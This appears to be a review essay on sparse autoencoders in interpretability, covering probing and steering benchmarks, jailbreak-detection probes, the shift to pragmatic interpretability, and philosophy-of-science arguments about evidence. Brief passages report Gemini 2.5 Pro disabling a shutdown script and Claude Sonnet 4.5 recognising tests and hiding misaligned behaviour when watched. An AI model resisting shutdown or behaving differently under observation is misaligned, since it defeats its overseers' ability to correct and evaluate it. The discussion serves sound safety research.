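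SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. On a task of spotting the phrase "living room", one latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its automatic label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it would miss the French phrase.

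Anthropic researchers had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, rather than its value on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat ordinary probes 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a good way of using the whole text too. Their blog post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, describes a pattern in which promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once Kantamneni and colleagues found a strong baseline, although they had wanted SAEs to win.

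Other researchers have reported good classification results with SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, argues that the two sets of results need not conflict, because the studies differ in how they combine tokens, which latents they use, and what they compare SAEs with. One of the positive studies, by Gallifant and colleagues, compared SAEs only with probes that saw a single token, which are easier to outperform.

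### Steering 500 concepts

Steering means changing a model's activations so that a chosen concept appears in its output. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this on two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. The steered model answered ordinary instructions, and another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that completely fails on one of them scores zero. They also measured how well each method detects a concept in text:

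| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting here means telling the model to include the concept. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights on examples that contain the concept. Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction.

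Bad labels partly explain the SAE's poor detection score. The concepts were machine-written descriptions of the SAE's own latents, and a latent with the wrong description will fail to detect the described concept. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a latent for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

The linear probe was nearly the best method for detection, but it steered worse than the SAE. A direction that reliably detects a concept may not put that concept into the output. A method's failure at one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will do at the other, and it would be a mistake to treat the two as a single measure of whether a method has found the right directions.

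### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues chose a task on which they thought SAEs should have an advantage. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, including those accompanied by a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's refusals. They then tested the probes on different jailbreaks and different collections of prompts. They predicted that a probe with only a few SAE latents would generalise better than one that could use every dimension of the activation, because it would pick up fewer accidental patterns.

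Contrary to expectation, the SAE probes generalized worse than an ordinary linear probe, which was almost perfect on the training data and had an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single SAE latent did much worse. Probes that used about 20 latents fit the training data and handled similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

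To see what had gone wrong, the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. The probe's performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and about 0.05 on unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly on the unfamiliar ones.

SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without learning anything about harm. Removing such clues probably improved the linear probe too, so the final comparison somewhat understates what the SAEs contributed.

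Smith and colleagues wrote that these results alone would not have changed their plans. They changed them because other groups had found similar results for probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), while clear successes were few and mostly on narrow tasks. If SAEs were a big step forward, they argued, "it should not be so hard to find compelling scenarios where they beat baselines". They planned to keep SAEs as one tool among several, and did not think everyone should stop working on them.

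### Would a network's real features have won?

There is good evidence that SAEs lose on these tasks, but much weaker support for the premise that they would have won if they had found real features.

An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so the latents can't contain information that the activation lacks. Given enough data, a linear probe on the activation would be hard to beat even with a perfect SAE. The SAE's only advantage would be in learning from few examples or in generalising. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a model's true representations might give only a mild advantage, and Smith and colleagues ended up unsure whether the best possible SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts.

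The tasks also use people's concepts rather than the network's. One reader of the DeepMind announcement pointed out that a model might represent a concept of harmful intent slightly different from the one behind the labels. If the two concepts agreed on 98% of prompts, a perfect dictionary would contain the model's concept, and a probe using that latent alone would get 2% of the labels wrong. A linear probe trained on the labels could do better because it isn't tied to the model's concept. The reader suggested predicting the model's behavior instead, such as whether it will refuse a request, which seems a fairer test of the recovery claim.

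The three studies aren't independent either. All of them relied mainly on Gemma Scope dictionaries, though Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on a Llama model. Suppose a dictionary of real features would lose such a comparison 70% of the time, and a dictionary without them 95% of the time. One loss would lower the probability that a dictionary has the real features from 40% to 33%. Three independent losses would lower it to 21%, but three losses with a shared cause would lower it only slightly more than one loss does.

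Even if sparse autoencoders had won these comparisons, that would have been weak evidence that they recover a model's real features, since Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random dictionaries can do nearly as well as trained ones on several tests. The comparisons are much better evidence about how useful the autoencoders are.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. More than a year of work on reconstruction and sparsity had produced little improvement that a user of probes would notice. This supports pessimism about the promise of further work of the same kind, without assuming anything about real features.

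### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 the DeepMind team went further and gave up its old goal of almost completely reverse-engineering networks, in favor of an approach it called "pragmatic interpretability". Researchers start from a safety problem and find a proxy task, meaning something they can measure on today's models that would show progress on the problem. They try the simplest methods first. They may still follow their curiosity for a limited time, often about two weeks, but should then show that their findings help with some task.

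The team gave several reasons. A nearly complete account of any large network still looked far off, whereas partial understanding had already been useful. Newer models had begun to show behaviour that used to be hypothetical, so researchers could study it directly. The team also thought it had spent too much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, without knowing how much accuracy was enough or what an improvement meant. It had learned more from trying SAEs on practical tasks, even when they failed.

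Its main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and measured a rate of zero, but the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. According to the DeepMind team, SAEs did no better here than simple steering, although the team would have expected them to supply cleaner directions for abstract concepts like this one.

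Sometimes the team could explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally disabled a script that was about to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team said in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

These are arguments about the relative promise of SAEs. Their conclusion is that the people working on SAEs would achieve more by doing something else, even if superposition is true and SAEs have some use.

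Others have drawn different conclusions from similar evidence. At Anthropic, Jack Lindsey's team still uses latents in its investigations, alongside probes, steering and prompting. The team finds practical tasks useful for checking a final result but not especially helpful for choosing what to do during an investigation. Lee Sharkey has moved away from SAEs without giving up on reverse-engineering. He has worked on parameter decomposition, which Shi and colleagues describe as a family of methods that split a network's trained weights, rather than its activations, into components. Doubts about SAEs are therefore not enough to justify the pragmatic turn, because they can also be a reason to look for a better way to decompose networks.

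### Better labels for steering

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute the premise that SAEs underperform. They argue that AxBench treated SAEs unfairly by relying on poor labels, and they propose a way to get better ones. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured how often it fired in a post and checked how well this predicted each tag. They dropped tags that had too few posts and latents that had little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches.

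With these labels, steering Gemma 2 9B through an SAE did about as well on several forums as LoRA had in AxBench. LoRA scored about 0.6 on that model in AxBench, and SAEs between 0.14 and 0.19. Prompting was still better.

The improvement is real but smaller than it looks. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's random sample of concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts that had a well-matched latent in the SAE. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests they were easier. The SAE nearly matched prompting on the rating for whether the concept appears at all, so most of the remaining gap must come from less fluent or less relevant answers. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering through latents as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in a product.

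The reply therefore corrects the earlier assessment of how useful SAEs are now, but doesn't reverse it. The method also loses one attraction of SAEs, because it needs labelled data and they don't. Latents chosen only for when they fire also tended to produce the matching topic when turned up, which may be the more interesting result. That fits the claim that the network computes with these latents, but a partly random dictionary might give the same result, and Jørgensen and Hansen's baselines didn't include one.

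### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that SAEs lose on the published tests but deny that those tests cover what SAEs are good for. In probing, steering and unlearning, the researcher names a concept at the start and the method acts on it. In other tasks the researcher is looking for the concept, for example when asking what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents when it does addition. A linear probe can't help with these questions until someone has thought of a concept to probe for, whereas an SAE supplies thousands of candidates. The concept can be a familiar one such as surprise, which a researcher may not have known predicts clicks.

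This is also a claim about present usefulness, and the DeepMind team largely agrees with it. Its question-mark latent was a discovery of this kind. In December the team still rated SAEs highly for finding things nobody was looking for, such as a goal other researchers had hidden in a model. The disagreement is mostly about how much research effort such uses justify.

For many discoveries, it doesn't matter whether the latents are the network's own features. If a latent suggests that surprising headlines get more clicks, a newspaper can test that with ordinary statistics, without the SAE. But to explain how a model does addition, the latents have to be what the model computes with. Peng and colleagues classify both as discovery, but only the explanation of addition depends on the recovery and use claims.

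The weakness of their reply is that discovery needs baselines too. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE latent to find that a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences contained many wrong labels, then found the same problem with logistic regression. In another dataset, they used a latent to find that text written by an AI was more likely to end in a full stop. They could also have learned this by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and looking at where it responded most. SAEs may be more convenient for such work, since other people have already trained and labelled them. But if the history of probing is a guide, the apparent advantage will shrink somewhat once people try hard to match it.

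Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, described a use that falls between the two categories. In his example, a classifier guesses people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on gender. The researcher knows the problem but has no labelled data that separates gender from profession, so she can't train a probe for gender. She can still read the descriptions of the latents that the classifier uses and switch off the ones about gender. Marks thinks much of the value of interpretability lies in cases like this, where people know what they want to remove but can't isolate it with data. He also acknowledged that deleting certain words works well on this task, which makes it a weaker demonstration than it first seemed.

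In the same discussion, Marks agreed that SAEs are closer to a sophisticated form of clustering than to a complete inventory of what a model represents. He wrote that people who had hoped for an inventory probably do need to change their views a lot. He had never counted on one, because he thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a rough version should be useful already. He largely agrees with the DeepMind team about what would count as success, but is more hopeful about achieving it.

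### In defence of curiosity

Some readers of the December announcement objected to how the team chose its projects. One argued that asking how research will be useful, especially within ten years, steers people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, certainly not before working out the theories. This reader later clarified that they had aimed their harshest criticism at other parts of AI safety research and considered pragmatic interpretability more principled.

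This objection is entirely about the promise of SAEs. Its proponents agree that SAEs perform worse than linear probes today, but dispute that this implies poor prospects. If the value of basic research comes mostly from rare and unpredictable breakthroughs, then a year of worse results is little evidence of what the research will eventually be worth.

One reply in the discussion was that most progress comes from modest improvements. We also remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded, and have forgotten most of the people who followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing. The DeepMind team conceded that undirected research might have a better chance of large breakthroughs, and said its members disagreed about how much of it to do. The team thought some of the field should do such work, but that too many people already preferred it.

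Even if the defence of curiosity succeeds, it applies equally to other ways of studying how networks represent things. A researcher who wants to understand this might reasonably conclude that SAEs are a distraction and work on toy models or the theory of superposition instead, and Newton's example would support that choice just as well.

### Why a group may leave what a field should keep

The DeepMind team could be right to leave SAE research even if the field should keep some people in it. Kitcher argues for dividing scientific labour because what is best for a community can differ from what looks best to each of its members.

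Ten researchers can work on either of two frameworks, exactly one of which is right. Framework A is right with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Each person working on the right framework has an independent 30% chance of establishing it, so n people succeed with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ. With a people on A and b on B, the community's chance of success is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7ᵃ) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7ᵇ)

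If all ten choose A because it is more likely to be right, they succeed 68% of the time. If six work on A and four on B, they succeed 85% of the time, the best result of any split. The first person on A adds 21 percentage points to the chance of success, the second adds 14.7, the third 10.3 and the fourth 7.2. The first person on B adds 9, so once three people are working on A, a fourth would do more good on B, even though B is probably wrong.

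This split can arise without anyone arranging it, though it may not happen without some incentive. Suppose that everyone working on the successful framework shares the credit equally, and that people move to wherever they expect the most credit. Eight will settle on A and two on B, because B is less likely to succeed but has fewer people to share the credit. The community then succeeds 81% of the time. Kitcher noted that a community of people who want credit can do better than one whose members all back the theory they think most likely. Michael Strevens later argued that the custom of giving credit only to whoever makes a discovery first also helps spread scientists sensibly across projects.

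Now let B stand for SAEs, and suppose that nine of the ten researchers start there. The community then has a 50% chance of success, which rises to 64% when the first person leaves. After five have left, four researchers remain on SAEs and six work on the alternative. If a sixth leaves, the chance of success falls slightly, and if all four leave, it drops to 68%. So the first five have a good reason to leave and the other four have a good reason to stay, even though all nine have the same evidence and agree about the probabilities.

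The DeepMind team's remark that the field was over-invested in SAEs is a claim about how many people should work on them, and it doesn't imply that the right number is zero. The team also had more to gain from leaving than most groups would, because it had access to Google's most capable models, whose internals outside researchers can't inspect. A university group, by contrast, can train and test SAEs on small public models with modest equipment.

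The invented case is simpler than the real one. SAEs and their alternatives aren't rivals of which exactly one is right, and findings about one often help with the other. There are also more than two choices: *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six directions in mechanistic interpretability, including pragmatic work, ambitious reverse-engineering and the study of how models learn. But the argument for spreading out depends on diminishing returns, and returns probably do diminish in each direction.

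Communication can undo a useful split of researchers between theories, as Kevin Zollman showed in 2010 with computer models of scientists who learn from one another's results. If everyone sees every result at once, an unlucky early failure can lead them all to abandon the better theory before anyone has tested it properly. The group does better if results spread slowly or if some members are stubborn. If both are true, however, the group can stay divided indefinitely instead of settling on the right answer.

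Zollman's example was research into the cause of stomach ulcers. Some doctors had long suspected bacteria, but in 1954 Eddy Palmer examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found none, and most researchers dropped the idea. Palmer had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. Robin Warren saw them in 1979 and later used a better stain, and he and Barry Marshall eventually showed that they cause most ulcers. Negative results about SAEs also spread quickly, and many of them come from the same few sets of public dictionaries. If those dictionaries have a correctable fault, such as too few active latents, people still working on SAEs are the most likely to find it.

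## When a working assumption is treated as an established result

Researchers who stay with an unconfirmed theory have to reason from it every day. They design methods around it, choose measurements that make sense only if it is true, and name their results in its terms. After a few years they can easily forget that nobody has confirmed it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls the idea that networks are built from features "a core, if not universal, working assumption" of the field.

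Researchers who use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can go from pursuing a theory to accepting it through a series of ordinary steps. A team assumes that a network stores features as directions, which is a reasonable basis for designing an SAE. They train the SAE and find latents that people can describe. They call these latents the network's features because they built the SAE to find features. A later paper then cites the team for having found features in the network. The only new evidence is that people can describe the latents, and this is weak evidence because partly random dictionaries also contain such latents.

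### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, the first author of DeepMind's 2025 announcement about SAEs, argued in 2024 that SAE researchers often assume much more than superposition. He thought there was good evidence that networks represent many things as directions. The stronger assumption, which he called the strong feature hypothesis, is that they represent everything this way and that each direction has a single meaning a person can understand in isolation. If this were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole network.

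As evidence, Smith pointed out that researchers interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it most, and often judge a dictionary by the share of its latents they can interpret this way. But a program can contain a variable that counts how many times a loop has run, which has a clear function but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network had a variable like that, reading texts would probably not reveal its function, so finding it would lower the dictionary's score.

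He also doubted that larger dictionaries bring more understanding. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A large enough dictionary may learn the nine combinations, such as "red circle", instead of the six features. It then has more entries but hides how the network combines colours and shapes.

Smith's most serious objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without storing it anywhere as a separate item. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, may prefer a move because a long search through possible continuations favoured it, and the reasons for that preference may not be written down anywhere in the program. Similarly, an animal's many separate habits can make it behave as if it were trying to maximise its number of descendants, even if it has no representation of that goal. A complete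 list of a model's features might therefore leave out a goal that the model in effect pursues. This is a problem for the proposal, which goes back to the toy-model work of 2022, to make models safe by listing and checking all their features.

One reply is that hardly anyone believes the strong hypothesis. Smith expected this reply and had no objection to it, since people can rely on a view they would never defend. Economists know that people aren't perfectly rational, but often use models in which they are. Another reply is that language models don't have AlphaZero's built-in search. Smith granted this, but he used chess only to show that a system can act for reasons it doesn't represent.

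Whether researchers need the strong hypothesis also depends on how they use the method. Someone who reads texts to find a few understandable latents needs only some latents to be understandable. Researchers rely on the strong hypothesis when they report the share of understandable latents as a measure of how well the dictionary describes the network. Similarly, Smith, who was working on SAEs himself, thought they could be useful for finding examples of worrying behaviour even if the strong hypothesis was false, but not for guaranteeing that there was nothing left to find.

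Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one correct set of parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole ecosystems without treating any one level as the real one. On this view, researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. The recovery claim would then need rewording, because there may be no single set of features to find. A dictionary would be easier to accept for some purposes, but researchers would still have to show that it was good enough for each one.

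### An audit of unstated assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, tried to measure how often researchers leave identification assumptions unstated. These are conditions that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from the data. For example, unless the dictionary matches the model's own units, a successful edit to a latent doesn't show that the model computes with that latent. Lin and Liu list three further assumptions behind SAE research: features don't break down into simpler ones, each feature has one meaning, and the dictionary contains all the features that matter.

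They began with ten well-known papers, chosen by hand from several branches of interpretability, and one person rated them all. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None included a test that could have shown the assumptions to be false, though three had a partial check. Five papers used a good score, such as a large effect from an intervention, to support a causal claim without saying what else had to be true for the claim to hold, and three more partly did so. The other two kept the score separate from the assumptions, and both were mainly about how such methods go wrong.

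In a larger audit, two raters independently assessed 30 papers. Again, none had a dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 substituted a score for an argument, depending on how the raters' disagreements are settled. Even on the stricter count, all six SAE papers did so, compared with two of the seven papers on activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. The raters often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

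The larger audit is weaker evidence than its count of 0 out of 30 suggests, because the raters read only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract has no room for a section on assumptions, so a count of 0 was almost guaranteed. The smaller audit searched the main texts but may have been too strict. It rated the 2023 paper on a one-layer model and the 2024 report on Claude 3 Sonnet as not explicitly stating their assumptions, although both openly treated the theory of features as unsettled. Neither specified which of its results depend on that theory.

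Lin and Liu want any paper that makes a causal claim to number its assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They borrow the practice from econometrics, where authors usually state what has to be true for a causal estimate to hold. Their case doesn't depend on the counts. They acknowledge that the practice could become a formality. But a team that starts calling its latents the network's features would have to write down that this is an assumption.

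### Rating the methods

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask what interpretability would need before people could use it to evaluate models. They set three standards. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could show it to be wrong. It should be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism again in new runs and on different data. And it should predict what the model will do in conditions nobody has tried. Their ratings are:

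| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models predict using concepts that experts have chosen, and attention methods identify which words a model weighs most heavily. No method meets all three standards. For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), Lee and colleagues point out that steering works on only some inputs and that latents depend on the training data. In one study they cite, a feature for refusing requests that was identified from chat data did not carry over to ordinary web text.

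An invented example shows why predictions are useful. Suppose that in a collection of text, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron in a translation model fires on these people and makes the model choose masculine words. The neuron might be detecting doctors, in which case the model is biased, or men, in which case it is translating correctly. Both interpretations fit all the data, and more examples from the same collection wouldn't distinguish them, but a sentence about a female doctor would.

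The ratings apply to whole families of methods, but people accept or reject particular claims. For example, anyone with the same dictionary can check that one of its latents responds to Arabic script. But the "no" for reproducibility is fair for the claim that a dictionary lists the network's own features, because dictionaries trained with different random seeds differ.

### Whether survival is evidence

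Someone might answer all this by pointing out that superposition has been the field's main theory for years and that nothing has replaced it. Richard Dawid, a physicist turned philosopher, has developed this kind of argument for string theory, which holds that particles are vibrations of tiny strings. Testing it directly would take energies far beyond any existing accelerator, but many physicists have trusted it for decades. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, argues that they can have good reasons:

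- Physicists have looked hard for another theory that would solve the same problem and have not found one.
- Earlier theories in the field that were in a similar position often turned out to be right when someone tested them.
- String theory explained things that nobody had designed it to explain.

Each of these observations suggests that few theories could work, and the fewer there are, the better the chance that physicists already have the right one. Dawid uses "right" to mean viable, which requires only that the theory's predictions agree with all the data anyone could collect within some range of experiments. He doesn't think such arguments can ever conclusively show that a theory is viable without tests.

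In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, failing to find a rival to a theory raises the theory's probability. They also saw the argument's main weakness, which is that the failure may cause an even larger rise in the probability that the problem is too hard for current science. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 30% chance a theory has no real rivals. It is 90% likely to be right if it has none and 20% likely if it has some, so its overall probability is 41%. Failing to find any rivals raises this to 68% if researchers would overlook existing rivals 20% of the time, but only to 44% if they would overlook them 80% of the time.

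So the argument needs evidence that the people looking for alternatives are good at finding them, and Dawid takes that evidence from the field's track record. He accepts that none of his three arguments gives much support alone. The philosopher Tushar Menon objected that Dawid had not shown the support to be more than negligible. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021) that the starting probabilities the argument needs are plausible in a successful field. His best example is the Higgs mechanism, which nearly all particle physicists trusted before anyone detected the Higgs boson in 2012.

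Cabrera, in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, thinks these are good arguments for pursuing string theory, which physicists can do without believing it. If string theory is the only serious candidate, it makes sense to keep working on it. Its resemblance to successful theories is an analogy, and scientists often use analogies to decide what to try next. Its surprising explanatory power shows how much physicists would gain if it were true. Dawid writes in *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence* that string theorists now often defend their work as worth pursuing, though he thinks the case for the theory's viability is as strong as it was 25 years ago.

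Cabrera grants that the theorem is valid, so the dispute is about how strong the support for a theory is. Anything that raises a theory's probability is some reason to believe it, but the increase may be enough to justify another year's work on the theory and still be far too small to justify relying on it.

Superposition does worse than string theory on nearly every count. There are several other explanations of polysemantic neurons. The search for alternatives has also been short, and most of the people who might have conducted it were training dictionaries instead. Papers that assume superposition don't count as part of that search, however many there are. The field also has no record of theories that people trusted before testing and then confirmed. Some of its record is a reason for less trust, since researchers have repeatedly found problems in methods that others were already using.

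Of Dawid's arguments, the one from unexpected connections applies best to interpretability, because superposition also suggested a link with adversarial vulnerability, though the link doesn't hold for every task. Dawid warns that problems can be connected for reasons unrelated to the theory. In language models, the statistics of text are an obvious candidate for such a reason, because they can produce describable latents even in a random network.

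Physicists can't build the accelerator they would need for their tests, but anyone with an open model can read its weights and run controls, so interpretability researchers don't have the same excuse for leaving a theory untested. If researchers could test a theory but haven't, its survival is little evidence that it is true.

### How much evidence a use requires

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner observed that we need stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. A simple calculation makes this exact. Suppose that relying on a claim brings a gain G if it is true and a loss L if it is false, both measured against not relying on it. If the claim has probability p, the expected value of relying on it is

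pG − (1 − p)L

This is positive when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > L / (L + G)

A team choosing its next experiment may have an option that makes sense only if a dictionary's latents are features of the network. The team loses a month if they aren't, and gains something worth four months of work if they are. The option is therefore worth choosing if the probability that the latents are features is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The loss is small partly because the experiment may show the team that the assumption was wrong.

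Suppose a company wants to cite a latent as evidence that a model is safe to release, and a mistake would do twenty times as much harm as a correct decision would do good. The threshold for relying on the claim is then 20/21, or a little over 95%. To reach that threshold, someone who starts at 40% needs evidence about 30 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Three independent passes are enough if true dictionaries pass the test 80% of the time and false ones 20%, but it takes 63 if the rates are 95% and 90%.

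Safety arguments also tend to depend on several claims. If an argument needs three independent claims to be true, each must have a probability of about 98.4% for all three to reach the threshold. A good alternative also raises the threshold, because G is the gain over not relying on the claim. If an ordinary probe would give the company three quarters of the benefit without the risk, G falls to a quarter of its value and the threshold for a single claim rises to almost 99%.

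Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that it also matters whether the conclusion is a warning or a reassurance. Subtracting the direction associated with recognising tests made misaligned behaviour appear, which was a good reason to distrust the original rate of zero. This reasoning holds even if the direction isn't one of the model's own features, provided the subtraction didn't cause the bad behaviour simply by damaging the model. Researchers can check that by subtracting random directions. A false alarm would mainly have led to some extra testing.

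Suppose instead that the rate had stayed at zero, and the company had offered this as evidence that the model behaves well when it doesn't recognise a test. That conclusion requires the direction to carry all of the model's ability to recognise tests. If other directions carried some of it, the model could still have recognised the test. The conclusion therefore depends on something close to the completeness claim, and if it is wrong, the company could release a dangerous model. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that ordinary behavioural tests handle badly. On present evidence, no SAE latent comes near 95% for this kind of use.

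### Unconfirmed does not mean unpromising

People who notice that others have accepted a theory too early sometimes overcorrect. The physicist Peter Woit was surprised that leading string theorists did not see the theory's lack of predictions as a reason to give it up, and chose to believe it instead. Cabrera objects that this leaves out the option of working on the theory without believing it. Lee Smolin, another prominent critic, distinguished working on the theory from believing it in at least one passage. He thought string theory was still worth studying but wanted more people to work on other approaches.

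The same mistake is easy to make with the audit and the ratings. They are good reasons not to rely on SAEs in a safety case, but they don't show that research on SAEs should stop. A 30% chance that a claim is true is far too low for certifying a model, but easily high enough to justify the month-long experiment. If lack of confirmation were enough to rule out further work, it would also rule out work on the alternatives, since nobody has confirmed a rival account of how large models store information. DeepMind had better reasons for giving SAEs a lower priority, because they came from comparing SAEs with other methods.

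Careful wording would prevent some of these mistakes, and overstatement occurs in both directions. Barez and colleagues write that by mid-2024 SAEs "enabled feature extraction at billion-parameter scale", which takes the recovery claim for granted. A version that states its stance would be:

By mid-2024, researchers had trained SAEs on large commercial models and could describe many of the latents. Their working hypothesis is that these latents are the models' own features, but nobody has established this.

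Lin and Liu go too far the other way when they write that "dictionary basis recoverability fails empirically". They are referring to the finding that about a third of the latents in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one. But a dictionary can miss many features and still be right about the ones it has. The finding supports something narrower:

The smaller dictionary left out about a third of what the larger one contained, so it is not a complete list. We don't yet know whether the latents it does contain are features of the network, but this is worth testing.
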